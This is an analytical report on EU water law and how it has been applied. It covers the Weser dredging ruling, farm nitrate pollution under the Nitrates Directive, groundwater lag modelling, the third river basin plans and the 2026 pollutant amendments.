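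Good institutions did not reliably produce ambition or clean water either. *Transforming European Water Governance?*, a comparison of 13 member states, groups France, the Netherlands and Spain as pioneers that had long managed water by river basin and had to change relatively little to comply. Yet Spain had no plans to report in 2012, and the Netherlands chose the lowest objectives it could. Sweden changed the most, moving water planning from administrative areas to new river basin authorities and opening participation to anyone interested, but all its fresh waters still failed on mercury. Poland already had some planning by river basin, though with little public involvement. Its first plans left so many waters unclassified that the agency could not use them in the forecast. Germany's 16 federal states kept responsibility for planning but had to start doing it by river basin.

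These are a few cases, and mercury in Swedish fish is weak evidence about Swedish planning. Still, a government could put in place all the authorities, plans and public meetings the directive required and remain free to decide how much cleaner its waters would get. In the first two rounds, no other government or working group could overrule that decision.

### The dredging of the Weser

In 2015 a court limited governments' freedom in a case about the lower Weser. German authorities had approved deepening three stretches of the river so that very large seagoing vessels could reach the ports of Bremerhaven, Brake and Bremen. According to the IUCN Academy of Environmental Law, the authorities accepted that the dredging, which they would have to repeat periodically, would harm the river's ecology, but argued that it would not push the river's ecological status into a lower class. They also argued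 that the project qualified for an exception in any case.

The law firm CMS's *ECJ ruling clarifies “deterioration” under Water Framework Directive* calls this the "status class theory". The environmental organisation BUND went to court, arguing that any harmful change counted as a deterioration.

In July 2013 the German Federal Administrative Court paused the case and referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The German commentary *Verschlechterungsverbot und Verbesserungsgebot der Wasserrahmenrichtlinie 2000/60/EG* (2015) describes the main one, which was whether Article 4 obliged an authority to refuse a project that might cause deterioration or only stated an aim for management plans. The Court of Justice also had to decide what counts as deterioration.

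The directive was ambiguous because it was a compromise. According to Mostert, the Parliament wanted binding objectives and the Council did not. The final text required states to act "with the aim" of reaching good status, which sounds like a duty to try, but also to take the "necessary measures" to prevent deterioration, which sounds like a duty to succeed. Governments could therefore read it as a planning exercise. The Dutch government did so, and its officials wrote the objectives into water plans without fully checking individual projects against them.

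The Court's adviser, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, recommended a strict definition of deterioration. Mondaq reports that he proposed counting any harmful change to a substance or quality element, whether or not it changed a class. He objected that if one element of a river was already very poor, the class theory would leave all the others almost unprotected.

On 1 July 2015 the Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its more important cases, decided that the directive's objectives bind individual projects. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-461/13* (2015), an authority may not approve a project that may cause deterioration unless an exemption applies. According to the Port of Hamburg's summary, *the Court of Justice of the European Union renders judgement*, the same rule covers a project that jeopardises reaching good status by the directive's deadline.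 The Court relied on the words "necessary measures", the directive's stated purpose and its drafting history.

The judges took a position between the two sides on what counts as deterioration. They held that it occurs when any single element falls by one class, or when an element already in the lowest class declines any further.

Under this definition, small harms can add up without legally counting as deterioration. Suppose the invertebrates in a hypothetical river score 0.78, where good status runs from 0.60 to 0.80, and five dredging projects each lower the score by 0.04. After four projects the score is 0.62, which is still good, so none of them has legally caused a deterioration. The fifth would lower it to 0.58, so the authority must refuse it. Earlier applicants can therefore use up the margin above the class boundary, leaving none for later ones. Under the Advocate General's reading,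 the first project would already have needed an exemption, but so would nearly every small harbour or bridge that did any measurable harm.

The test is stricter for rivers that are not yet in good status, because the authority must also ask whether a project would hinder their recovery. Under this second part of the ruling, a project can fail even if it changes no class.

### What changed for permits

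Before the ruling, an authority that followed the class theory only had to ask whether a project would change a water body's overall class. Now it has to predict the effect on each element, from fish to algae, and refuse the project if any of them may drop a class, unless an exemption applies. A port can still deepen its channel, but the project will usually need the Article 4(7) exemption for new physical changes, and the government must show publicly that it meets the conditions.

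Some governments changed little after the ruling. The Dutch water minister told parliament that it supported the country's approach, because the judges had not said how authorities should apply the objectives to projects. Mostert writes that the minister was right about what the judges had not said, but that this did not show that the Dutch approach complied with EU law. In 2020 Dutch officials were still assessing projects only for their effect on the concentrations of substances in the water, and not for changes to the shape of a river bed, such as those caused by dredging.

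*Ground Breaking Landmark Case on Environmental Quality Standards?* (van Rijswick and Backes, 2015) considers what the judgment meant for quality standards across EU environmental law, not only for water.

A French decree of 2018 let authorities disregard short-term effects with no lasting consequences when they checked projects against the objectives for water. The association France Nature Environnement challenged the decree, and France's highest administrative court referred the question to the Court of Justice. In Case C-525/20, decided in May 2022, the Court ruled that authorities may not ignore temporary effects unless these clearly have little impact by their nature and cannot cause deterioration. A project that would lower an element's class for a few months therefore needs an exemption, as it would for lasting damage. The 2026 exemption for short-lived damage came after this ruling.

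### Whether the Court could do what the network could not

A government could in effect veto guidance in the Common Implementation Strategy, but it could not veto the Weser ruling. The case that led to the ruling could also be brought by an organisation that would have had at most an advisory seat in the network. Mostert argues that some parties would not get a hearing at all if they could not sue. For new projects, then, the Court supplied some of the pressure that the network lacked, by setting a clear rule where the network had offered guidance.

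The Dutch experience with nitrogen shows how strong such pressure can become. The government had a programme, similar to its approach to water, for approving projects that added nitrogen to protected nature areas. After the Court of Justice ruled on the programme in 2018, the highest Dutch administrative court decided in 2019 that authorities could not use it to approve new activities. Many building projects stopped, and farmers and builders blocked motorways in protest. By 2020 nothing comparable had happened over water, and the Commission had not opened a case against the Netherlands over its handling of the directive's objectives.

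Litigation is also slow and selective. The Court took two years just to answer the Weser questions. In 2018 the Commission received 339 complaints across all areas of environmental law and took ten cases to the Court. The fines can be severe, though. That year the Court ordered Italy to pay €25 million for breaching the sewage directive, and €30 million more for every six months of further delay. But in sewage cases the Commission can point to a town without a treatment plant, whereas a government that has extended its deadlines under the Water Framework Directive to 2027 is much harder to win a case against until then.

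Binding objectives may also discourage governments from setting ambitious ones. Dutch officials had learned this in the early 2000s, when courts annulled permits for projects that failed the EU air quality standards the government had written into its tests. Mostert gives that episode as one reason why the Netherlands kept its water objectives out of permit decisions, along with pressure from farmers and budget cuts. A government that expects judges to enforce every objective has a reason to designate more waters as heavily modified or to lower their targets, as long as it can justify this in its plans.

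The largest gap in the ruling is that judges can use it to stop only projects that an authority has to approve, such as a dredged channel or a new factory. The 500 farmers around the invented lake may need no individual approval to spread slurry. If the lake gets worse even though all of them follow the general rules, a campaigner has no permit to challenge.

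## Since 1991: why pollution from farmland outlasted the plans

The farmers around such a lake have general rules to follow, and in much of Europe they have had them since the 1990s. The Water Framework Directive made the two 1991 directives, on urban sewage and on nitrate from farming, compulsory parts of every programme of measures. Pollution from sewage fell a great deal, but pollution from farms fell for roughly two decades and then stopped falling across much of the EU.

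### A pipe and a field

A treatment plant deals with pollution that sewers have already collected. The operator can measure the phosphorus coming in and going out, and if the plant removes 80% of it, the river receives a fifth of the plant's old load from then on. One organisation runs the plant and can spread the cost over every household connected to it.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Nitrates Directive* (2026) attributes much of the fall in phosphorus in European rivers and lakes since the early 1990s to the sewage law and the switch to phosphate-free detergents. In the Danube, between 1996 and 2021, phosphorus dropped quickly as towns built treatment plants, while nitrate fell more slowly and by less. *Shifting waters*, a paper on freshwater parasites, describes the recovery of the Emscher in western Germany, which for decades was an open concrete sewer where little lived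 except worms and bacteria. Engineers restored the river in stages between 1993 and 2023, and animals returned, including the parasites that depend on them. Because restoring a concrete channel involves more than cleaning the water, sewage treatment alone can't explain the recovery.

Pollution leaves a field by several routes, and nobody collects it. The Commission estimates that crops take up only about 60% of the nitrogen EU farmers apply, and the rest escapes. Nitrate dissolves easily, so rain washes it past the roots into groundwater, which may feed a stream years later. Heavy rain carries slurry and soil over the surface. Some of the nitrogen in manure turns into ammonia gas, which drifts off and settles on other people's land or lakes. Phosphorus tends to stay in the soil and leaves mainly when the soil erodes or water runs off it.

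A very small amount of nitrogen can do harm. Suppose 300 millimetres of rain drain through a field each year, or 3 million litres per hectare. Water at the drinking-water limit of 50 milligrams of nitrate per litre contains about 11.3 milligrams of nitrogen, so about 34 kg of nitrogen per hectare would bring all that water to the limit, if none of it breaks down on the way. Many lakes and coastal waters are more sensitive to nitrate than people are. The European Commission notes that an annual average above 10 milligrams of nitrate per litre will often be too high for good ecological status. With the same drainage, a field reaches that level by losing less than 7 kg of nitrogen per hectare, which a farmer who applies 200 kg would hardly notice.

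This is also why officials struggle to trace a load back to a farm. A sample from the river mouth gives the total for everyone upstream, and one farm's nitrate is chemically the same as its neighbour's. To divide the total up, officials would need to know what each farmer spread, what the crop took up, how much it rained and which way the water went. They generally rely on models for this, as with the competing estimates for Lough Neagh, and they regulate what farmers do instead of what reaches the water. An inspector can establish that a farmer spread slurry in December, but not how much of it ended up in the lake.

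Past pollution adds to the difficulty. Phosphorus builds up in farm soil and in the mud of lake beds, and both can release it for decades. Suppose the mud of the invented lake releases 2,000 kg of phosphorus a year. If the lake can take 10,000 kg, the 500 farms can contribute only 8,000 kg between them, or 16 kg each instead of 20, partly to make up for what earlier farmers did.

### How long a cut takes to show

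Groundwater has a similar delay, and a simple mixing model shows how it works. Suppose the water in an aquifer contains 60 milligrams of nitrate per litre. Farmers then cut their inputs so far that the water draining from their fields contains only 40, well below the limit of 50. The model treats the aquifer as a single well-stirred tank, so the new water mixes with the old at once. If water stays underground for 20 years on average (the mean residence time), the concentration after *t* years is:

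C(t) = 40 + (60 − 40) × e^(−t/20)

It reaches 50 when e^(−t/20) is one half, so t = 20 × ln 2, or about 14 years. That is more than two of the directive's six-year planning cycles, even though the farmers in this example did everything necessary on the first day. The extension for natural conditions is meant for delays like this.

In the model, it is also hard to tell a plan that needs more time from one that is failing. The next table compares this cut with two weaker ones, which leave 48 or 52 milligrams in the draining water.

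| Years after the cut | Long-run level 40 | Long-run level 48 | Long-run level 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 6 | 54.8 | 56.9 | 57.9 |
| 12 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 56.4 |
| 18 | 48.1 | 52.9 | 55.3 |
| 24 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 54.4 |
| Reaches 50 after | 14 years | 36 years | Never |

After one planning cycle, nitrate readings under a programme that will succeed in 36 years differ by only one milligram from those under a programme that never will. Ordinary variation between wet and dry years could easily hide that difference. A minister who says the measures are working and the water just needs time may be right, but the readings would look nearly the same if he were wrong.

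Water in a real aquifer does not mix as fully as it would in a stirred tank. If it moved through the ground in the order it entered, without mixing, readings at the wells would stay the same for 20 years and then drop to 40. Most groundwater probably behaves in some way between these two extremes, and it often has layers of different ages.

Measured delays vary about as much as the theory suggests. *WaterMARKE*, a project of Teagasc, Ireland's farm research and advice agency, distinguishes the lag between a polluting event and the pollution that follows from the lag between a remedy and the recovery. The best figures in the European Commission's evaluation are for the second lag in French rivers. The Joint Research Centre compared nitrate in these rivers with earlier reductions in what farmers applied, and estimated response times of one to ten years, with the strongest correlation at six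 to seven years. Groundwater took from a few years to several decades to respond, depending on its depth and the rock. The French figure is an average, so it is a poor guide to any one river. But if other rivers respond similarly, measures that governments started at the end of 2012 would have shown much of their benefit in about 2019, four years after the deadline for good status.

### What the Nitrates Directive asks of farmers

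The Nitrates Directive of 1991 has no such deadline. According to its preamble, improvements may take many years in some countries. The directive requires governments to identify waters that contain more than 50 milligrams of nitrate per litre, waters that suffer from eutrophication (excessive growth of algae and plants caused by surplus nutrients), and waters at risk of either. Governments can either designate the land that drains into these waters as a "nitrate vulnerable zone" and impose binding rules on the farms there, or apply the rules to the whole country, as twelve member states now do. The rules cover more than two thirds of the EU's farmland.

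Most of the rules are about timing. In autumn and winter, crops take up little nitrogen and there is plenty of rain to wash it away, so farmers may not spread during a closed season. They also need tanks large enough to hold the manure until spring, because a farmer whose tank is full may have nowhere else to put it. Other rules limit spreading beside streams, on steep slopes and on frozen or waterlogged ground. Farmers must also practise "balanced fertilisation", which means working out how much nitrogen the crop will need, subtracting what the soil and manure already supply, and applying no more than the difference.

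The strictest rule limits manure in the vulnerable zones to 170 kg of nitrogen per hectare per year. The Commission first proposed the limit as the manure of two dairy cows per hectare. Manure has its own limit because it releases nitrogen slowly and unpredictably, and because animals produce it whether or not crops need it. In the first year, the nitrogen in slurry is only 30 to 70% as effective as the same amount of nitrogen in bagged fertiliser.

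The 170 kg limit does not guarantee clean water. By the earlier calculation, a field that receives the full amount brings its drainage water to the drinking-water limit if a fifth of the nitrogen leaches out, even without chemical fertiliser. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2026), the 170 kg limit is not enough on its own where livestock are very concentrated. Like the rules around Lough Neagh, it caps what each hectare receives but not how many hectares drain into the same water.

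Governments can also ask for permission to exceed the limit. The first exemption, known as a derogation, dates from 2002, and by 2013 six countries had one, typically for 220 to 250 kg. Derogations have some scientific basis, because grass grows for more of the year than maize and takes up more nitrogen. But the Commission now concludes that spreading well above the limit often led to more water and air pollution, particularly where many farms in one area did it. It also concludes that derogations left farms dependent on intensive production. Since 2013 it has steadily reduced the number of derogations.

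### The Commission's evaluation of July 2026

On 15 July 2026 the Commission published its first comprehensive evaluation of the directive, and found it "overall effective". The groundwater data are less favourable. From 1992 to 1995, 15.8% of monitoring stations exceeded the limit in the six countries that then reported. Since 2012 the share has stayed slightly above 13% across the EU. The two figures cover different countries and networks, so the small drop between them is weak evidence of improvement. In a smaller set of stations that the European Environment Agency has followed since 1992, the average has barely changed since the mid-1990s, at about 21 milligrams per litre.

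Nitrate in rivers fell from the 1990s until the 2010s, then began to rise. The Commission compared 21,918 surface-water stations that had reported in both of the last two periods and found that concentrations rose between 2016 and 2023. It suspects droughts and an increase in fertiliser and manure use in the mid-2010s, which would have taken a few years to affect the water. In the reports for 2016 to 2019, governments classed 36% of rivers, 32% of lakes and 81% of marine waters as eutrophic.

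The European Commission argues that stable nitrate levels in groundwater are a success, because nitrate had been rising for decades before 1991 and farm production has kept growing since. I think this is partly right. Fertiliser use began to fall in the 1990s, and the nitrogen surplus (what farmers put on the land minus what they harvest) shrank until about 2010. But nobody carried out an impact assessment in 1991, so there is no forecast of what would have happened without the law. A year later the EU also began to replace its support for farm prices with payments to farmers, which weakened the incentive to use extra fertiliser to raise yields, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The Commission estimates from modelling that the directive reduced total nitrate emissions by about 16% and ammonia emissions by 3%. That is a useful reduction, but farms around the invented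 lake needed to cut their phosphorus by a third.

Interest groups drew selectively on the evaluation. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a campaign group, emphasises in *Nitrates Directive remains necessary, relevant and effective to protect EU waters* (2026) that the law is sound and that governments have failed to enforce it, but does not mention the recent rise in river nitrate. Copa-Cogeca, the main lobby for European farmers and their cooperatives, accepts that the directive brought large improvements in its early years. But it cites the stalled progress and the rising cost of compliance as signs that the 1991 law is outdated, according to Agrozona's *Copa-Cogeca разкритикува оценката на ЕК за Директивата за нитратите*, a report in the Bulgarian farming press. Both groups agree that the waters are not recovering as they should, but the EEB wants the existing rules enforced and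 Copa-Cogeca wants them rewritten.

### Farm subsidies, milk and who pays

For much of this period, the EU regulated farm nutrients while encouraging farmers to keep livestock. The Common Agricultural Policy still paid farmers per animal after its 1992 reform, so they had little reason to produce less manure, and the amount kept rising in most of the older member states. From 2003 the EU tied subsidies to compliance with environmental law, including the Nitrates Directive, and the Commission reports major improvements on farms as a result. The threat of losing part of a subsidy may well have done more than fines to bring about these improvements.

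In 2015 the EU abolished its milk quotas, which had limited how much each country could produce. Dairy herds grew in some member states, often in places that already had many cows. Water authorities did not make the decision to end the quotas and could not reverse it through river basin plans. Prices also affect how much fertiliser farmers use. A farmer doesn't know in spring how good the harvest will be, and when fertiliser is cheap it makes sense to apply enough for a good year, because the extra yield in good years pays for the waste in bad ones. When prices soared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, farmers applied less in 2022 and 2023, without any new water rule.

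The money involved explains some of the resistance. The European Commission estimates the following yearly amounts:

| Item | Billion euros a year |
|---|---|
| Damage from farm nitrogen, in water and air | 68 to 182 |
| Damage that the directive prevents | 10 to 22 |
| Cost of applying the directive, to farms and authorities | 2.8 to 3.1 |
| Part of that cost that farms bear as net adjustment costs | About 1.5 |

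The damage figures are rough. They rest on 2008 emission levels, and their range runs from the median of the published estimates to the average. Even so, the benefits are three to seven times the costs, and the adjustment costs come to about 0.4% of the standard output of EU farming. The political problem is that these costs fall mostly on intensive livestock farms in a few regions, which know what they stand to lose. The benefits are spread among swimmers, fishing businesses, tourists and everyone who drinks the water, few of whom will lobby ministers about nitrate.

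Where the rules are too weak, water customers pay for the pollution. A Danish study cited in the evaluation put the cost of removing nitrate from water at €0.15 to €1.60 per cubic metre, and the cost of preventing it at €0.02 to €0.26. For this reason, some water companies in Germany and France pay farmers near their wells to use less fertiliser. This probably saves their customers money, but it reverses the principle that the polluter pays. EurEau (2026), the association of Europe's water utilities, welcomed the evaluation but complained of insufficient implementation in some member states.

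The EU loosened the manure rules in February 2026, a few months before the evaluation appeared. An act known as RENURE lets governments allow certain fertilisers made from processed manure above the 170 kg limit. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB) calculates that this raises the permitted amount of manure nitrogen by nearly 50%. These fertilisers are meant to replace chemical fertiliser, so total nitrogen on a field need not rise if farmers use less of the chemical kind. But the Commission acted before it had finished its own evaluation of the limit. The EEB's *Commission's Nitrates Directive weakening draws EU watchdog scrutiny in broader maladministration case* (2026) reports that the European Ombudswoman will consider the group's complaint about the procedure in a wider inquiry.

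### What happened to the animals in the rivers

Nitrate readings do not show whether river life recovered. The best evidence for that is a study of insects, snails, worms and other river invertebrates, which officials also use to judge ecological status. *The recovery of European freshwater biodiversity has come to a halt* (Haase, Bowler and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,816 series of samples collected from rivers in 22 countries between 1968 and 2020. It includes only sites with at least eight years of samples, collected with the same method and effort throughout. Changes in testing therefore can't explain the trends, though they could explain differences between the first and second river basin plans.

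The number of kinds of animal at a site rose by 0.73% a year on average. A site with 30 kinds would have had about 34 or 35 after 19 years, the average length of a series. But the number of kinds fell at 30% of the sites. The total number of animals rose by 1.17% a year, though some of the added animals were foreign species such as the New Zealand mud snail. Among native species, the number of animals rose by only 0.26% a year, and the researchers put the probability of any rise at 0.61.

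The trend in the number of kinds, estimated over overlapping ten-year windows from 1990 to 2020, was positive in the early windows, weakened from about 2010 and reached zero by about 2013. The recovery had stopped but not reversed, while about 60% of Europe's monitored rivers were still below good ecological status.

Haase and colleagues also found that sites downstream of dams, towns and cropland gained less, as did sites that had warmed faster. They think the gains of the 1990s and 2000s mostly reflect better sewage treatment, and that such measures now offer diminishing returns. This fits the contrast between pollution from pipes and pollution from fields, and the gains stalled at roughly the time farm nitrogen surpluses stopped falling.

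The study doesn't prove that farm nutrients caused the stall. It measured how much of the land was cropland, not how much fertiliser farmers put on it, and cropland also sends pesticides and soil into rivers. The data are observational, as Haase and colleagues say, and the sites were those with long records, so they may not represent European rivers in general. The stall also doesn't show that the Water Framework Directive failed, because its first measures came into operation at about the time the gains ended, and nobody knows what the rivers would have looked like without them.

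### Ireland's catchment advisers

Charles Sabel, who helped develop the theory of experimentalist governance, has looked for a better way to deal with farms in Ireland. His project with Ireland's National Economic and Social Council, *Agriculture, Climate Change and Water*, examines how the environment agency, the state food board, Teagasc, the dairy cooperatives and the farm organisations came to work together. It describes their collaboration as promising and quite novel because it is neither wholly top-down nor bottom-up. Sabel and the political scientist David Victor also discuss Ireland's approach in their book *Fixing the Climate*.

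The work centres on two programmes, LAWPRO and ASSAP. Scientists from LAWPRO, which the local authorities run, study the streams in a chosen catchment to find the sources of pollution. Advisers from ASSAP then visit the farms there and suggest remedies, which the farmers are free to refuse. Teagasc's researchers have worked on the same problem with ten pilot farms, where they assessed the risk of phosphorus loss in detail, chose measures to match it and trained advisers to apply them.

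This approach avoids the tracing problem, because an adviser can see rain washing slurry from a yard into a ditch without knowing the farm's share of the phosphorus in the lake. Targeting can also make the total much easier to reach. Suppose the 15,000 kg entering the invented lake comes unevenly, with 100 farms beside the streams losing 90 kg each and the other 400 losing 15 kg each. If those 100 cut their losses to 40 kg each, the load falls to 10,000 kg and the lake clears, without the changes that a uniform rule would require on the other 400.

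The results so far are much better for cooperation than for water. The *ASSAP Expert Review Final Report* (2022) called for the local networks to keep farmers' trust after the advisers moved on, and for the ordinary advisory services, public and private, to refocus on sustainability. It also included the question "Is it having the desired impact on water quality?", which suggests that the effect on water was not yet established. *Climate Policy for Ruminant Agriculture*, from University College Dublin, describes water quality as deteriorating in nine catchments, badly enough that Ireland would probably lose its derogation from the manure limit if the trend continued. This doesn't show that the advisers failed, since the catchments they visited might have got even worse without them. Finding out would require comparing catchments with and without visits for longer than the rivers take to respond.

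Ireland also worked against its own advisers, who were helping some farmers to lose fewer nutrients while the derogation allowed others to spread more manure than the general limit. An Taisce, the National Trust for Ireland, challenged the arrangement in the Irish High Court, which referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2026) deals with the derogation under the Nitrates Directive, the Water Framework Directive and EU habitats law together. The advice is voluntary, and the advisers have no say in the legal dispute over how much manure the law should allow.

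### Lag, weak rules or the wrong kind of law

Governments often blame missed targets on how slowly nature recovers. This is a credible explanation for groundwater and for lakes with phosphorus in their mud, some of which would be failing today even if every farm around them had been perfect since 2000. It is much weaker for rivers. If French rivers respond within ten years, they finished responding to 1990s farming long ago, and unless deep groundwater feeds them, the nitrate in them today comes mostly from recent farming. A lag could explain why concentrations rose again only if the rise was a delayed effect of farmers applying more nitrogen in the mid-2010s, which would not be slow recovery.

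The evidence that measures were too weak is stronger. The European Commission found that governments often set fertiliser limits above the levels recommended for land with a low risk of leaching, and didn't lower them enough where the risk was higher. They tended to base the limits on the amount most profitable for the farmer. Where they relied on voluntary schemes, few of the biggest polluters joined. In the Mar Menor, a lagoon in south-eastern Spain, decades of nutrient pollution led to an algal bloom in 2016 and killed marine animals in 2019 and 2021. In 2024 the Court of Justice found that Spain had failed to take the additional measures required in several regions, including Murcia, where the lagoon lies.

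Conflicting policy explains much of why the measures were weak. The governments that write the rules also answer to farmers who have borrowed money to expand and who compete with farmers elsewhere. In July 2025 the Netherlands asked for a new derogation, and in December its agriculture minister told parliament that she would not proceed with the next nitrate programme "in the current political context", according to a letter the European Commission sent her, *Protection of water against pollution* (2025). Dutch officials know a great deal about manure, so missing knowledge explains little of the Dutch case.

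I don't think the record supports the remaining possibility, that this kind of law can't reach scattered sources at all. The nitrogen surplus fell substantially in Denmark, Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, mostly between 1990 and 2010, and binding rules for farms were at least part of the cause. But the two directives don't connect the limit for a lake to limits for each farmer. The Water Framework Directive sets a standard for the lake and lets each government decide whether farmers need a permit, while the Nitrates Directive limits what a farmer does on a hectare, regardless of what the lake can take. Its Article 5 does oblige governments to tighten their programmes when these prove insufficient, but the Commission usually acts only once the water has failed to improve, and by then the failure may reflect decisions made ten years earlier.

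Some countries shorten that wait by sampling the water that drains from selected fields, just below the roots, where a change in fertiliser shows up long before it reaches a deep well or a river. In the mixing model, those samples would show 40, 48 or 52 from the start, so officials could tell almost at once which of the three programmes they had.

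## 2019 to December 2026: the last deadline and the reopening of the law

In 2019 the European Commission gave its own answer to whether the water law was badly designed or badly applied. It published a fitness check, its term for an evaluation of several related laws together. The check covered the Water Framework Directive and the directives on groundwater, pollutant limits in surface water, and floods.

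In 2019 the Commission concluded that the four laws were "broadly fit for purpose", according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/805* (2026), which amended three of them. The Commission also found that more than half of Europe's water bodies had an exemption. It blamed the slow progress partly on governments that were slow to act and short of money, and partly on other laws that took too little account of water. It recommended more frequent electronic reporting and, according to the Council, saw room for improvement in tackling chemical pollution.

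The Commission called the law fit for purpose, even though more than half of the waters it covers are exempt from some part of it, because it was distinguishing the law from its application. A government that paid for its measures and set strict enough rules for its farmers could have brought many more waters to good status under the existing text. But the text also let governments do neither and extend the deadline twice, so the law itself allowed some of the delay.

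### The third plans

Governments had to send the Commission their third river basin management plans by March 2022. Many were late, and the Commission started legal proceedings against every state in breach. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece, Ireland, Malta, Portugal and Slovenia had still not sent theirs by 30 September 2023, the cut-off date for the European Commission's *Implementation of the Water Framework Directive* (2025). That review therefore covers the other 20 member states, with about 97,000 surface water bodies and 15,000 groundwater bodies. The Commission published it in February 2025, using monitoring data from 2016 to 2021. The data were by then between three and nine years old, and governments had less than three years left before the final deadline.

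| Share of water bodies | First plans | Second plans | Third plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface waters, good ecological status | 42% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| Surface waters, good chemical status | No reliable figure | 33.5% | 26.8% |
| Groundwater, good chemical status | 83% | 82.2% | 86% |
| Groundwater, good quantity | 89% | 92.4% | 95% |

Only the last two columns are roughly comparable, because the first covers a different group of countries. Ecological status is the measure closest to what most people mean by a healthy river, and the difference between the second and third plans is about 400 water bodies out of 97,000. Most governments told the Commission that they did not expect all their waters to reach good ecological status by 2027.

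Groundwater looks better, but the Commission doubts the figures for quantity. Groundwater's share of all the water countries take rose from 19% in 2000 to 23% in 2019. Some countries did not allow for the water that connected wetlands and rivers need. The data also stop before a run of very dry years. Several governments expect more of their aquifers to be at risk of failing on quantity by 2027.

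### Decline, standstill or better measurement

The European Environment Agency gives almost the same ecological figure, 39.6%, but describes it as a continuing decline, from 42.4% in the second plans. The new figure uses later data from 25 member states, while the old one covered all 27. Without the two missing countries, Finland and Hungary, the old figure would be 40.5%, so their absence accounts for about two thirds of the apparent drop. Adding Norway, which is not in the EU but applies the directive, would raise the new figure to 47%.

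The agency's figure fell by 0.9 points across 25 countries and the Commission's rose by 0.4 across 20, but both changes are small compared with the changes in how governments measure. Some governments had redrawn or reclassified many water bodies. Most had extended their monitoring to waters whose status had been unknown, and some now tested for more substances against stricter limits. Many still relied on expert judgement, or on results from similar waters, instead of sampling. So neither figure is good evidence that Europe's waters as a whole got better or worse.

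The 6.7-point drop in chemical status looks more alarming, since it would be roughly 6,500 water bodies. Lithuania had the largest national fall, 98.7%, probably because its government now lists 94.6% of its surface waters as having unknown chemical status, rather than because nearly every river became polluted within six years. Denmark and Estonia also reported the chemical status of most of their surface waters as unknown, more than 20 years after the directive took effect.

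A few pollutants that occur almost everywhere, such as mercury, flame retardants, and compounds formed by burning coal or wood, probably account for most of the rest of the fall. Without them, 81% of surface waters would have good chemical status. The same calculation for the second plans also gives 81%, since 3% of waters failed on other substances and the status of 16% was unknown. This suggests that pollution from the substances governments can most easily control at source changed little. The mercury is still harmful, and power stations and other sources are still adding to it.

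In the preamble to the 2026 directive, the Parliament and the Council put the share of waters in good chemical status at 38% in 2021. This figure also seems out of date, since it matches the one in the second plans and is well above the Commission's 26.8%. The preamble cites an agency report covering fewer countries, which may explain the gap.

The evidence of improvement is better for particular groups of plants and animals. In lakes, floating algae, bottom-dwelling plants and invertebrates all improved, as did invertebrates in rivers. Because of the one-out-all-out rule, these gains don't show in the overall share of waters with good ecological status, which has stayed at around 40% for three rounds of plans. But the rule can't explain why nutrient levels have stopped falling.

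### The missing calculation

The Commission also asked what governments had done with their second plans. Governments never carried out a considerable number of the measures they had announced. The most common obstacle was a lack of money (86% of cases), followed by unexpected delays (81%), missing national rules (70%) and governance problems (57%). In some places, authorities could not get the land they needed.

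A more basic fault in the planning is that the third programmes of measures are often long lists of actions with no clear assessment of how far the water is from good status, and many leave out the costs. For the invented lake, this assessment is the calculation showing that 5,000 kg too much phosphorus enters each year. Without it, nobody can tell whether planting strips of land beside streams would close a tenth of the gap or all of it.

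The Commission had recommended these calculations for farm pollution in its previous review, but few governments presented the necessary cuts in their third plans. It says more radical measures are needed to get nutrient levels falling again, and that these "could be politically difficult to adopt". A government that calculates the gap also has to tell its farmers how large it is, which may be one reason so few presented the cuts.

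The review does contain some signs of institutional learning. The European Commission's staff paper, *EU Overview* (2025), describes how Germany cut the number of responsible authorities to one for each of its ten river basin districts. Germany finished all ten plans on time, which the Commission thinks may be partly due to the change. Estonia, by contrast, increased its number of authorities from three to nine.

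Public consultation was similarly mixed. Nearly every country consulted widely, and Austria, Finland and Sweden used advisory groups, but many plans do not explain what happened to the comments. Lithuania gave the public five months to respond instead of the required six.

By then the Common Implementation Strategy had produced 38 guidance documents, and its members had agreed on the electronic format for reporting the plans. But seven of the 20 countries, including Denmark, Poland and Sweden, either did not use the format or used it so late that the Commission had to copy most of their data out of PDF files. Reluctance was not the only cause, because the platform had technical problems. As a result, the Commission did not have comparable data when it needed them, despite the agreement on a common format.

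### The amendments of 2026

The Commission responded to the finding about chemical pollution with a proposal in 2022. The Parliament adopted its position in April 2024 by 452 votes to 43. Its negotiators reached a compromise with the Council in September 2025, after four rounds of political talks and 34 technical meetings. The resulting Directive (EU) 2026/805 took effect in May 2026, and governments have until 21 December 2027 to write it into national law.

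Most of it concerns pollutants. The best-known are PFAS, a large family of industrial chemicals often called "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down. Monitoring has found them at more than 70% of the EU's groundwater measuring points. According to the European Parliament's *Protection of groundwater against pollution and environmental quality standards* (2026), the surface water limit for a group of PFAS together is 0.0044 micrograms per litre. The groundwater limit for 20 PFAS is the same as in the drinking water law and will change automatically if that law does. A separate limit covers the four most dangerous PFAS. The EU also added several medicines to its pollutant lists and classed bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, as a priority hazardous substance, which governments must phase out. It took the weedkiller atrazine off the EU-wide list, but countries where it is still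 a problem must keep controlling it.

The rules on combined effects matter more for this report. Until now officials have mostly checked one substance at a time, so a river could pass every test and still contain a harmful mixture. The new directive limits the total concentration of many listed pesticides in fresh surface water to 0.2 micrograms per litre. For example, if a river contained four of them at 0.06 each and the limit for each one alone were 0.1 (both figures are invented), it would pass all four separate tests but fail the combined limit, because the total is 0.24. The reasoning is the same as for the 500 farms, applied to chemicals.

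The EU will also try out a test that doesn't require officials to know which chemicals are present. For two years from January 2030, governments must measure how strongly water samples act like the hormone oestrogen. They have to sample at least four times a year and compare the results with ordinary chemical tests for three hormones. The results will not count towards a water body's status during the trial. The Commission will then publish a comparison and use it to consider setting a limit for the combined effect, which could eventually replace many separate tests. The directive's own text rarely sets up anything this close to an experiment.

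Governments get a long time to comply:

| Standards | Good status due by December | Latest date after the one permitted extension |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter limits for 14 substances already listed for surface water | 2033 | 2039 |
| 25 new entries on the surface water list | 2039 | 2045 |
| New EU limits for groundwater | 2039 | 2045 |

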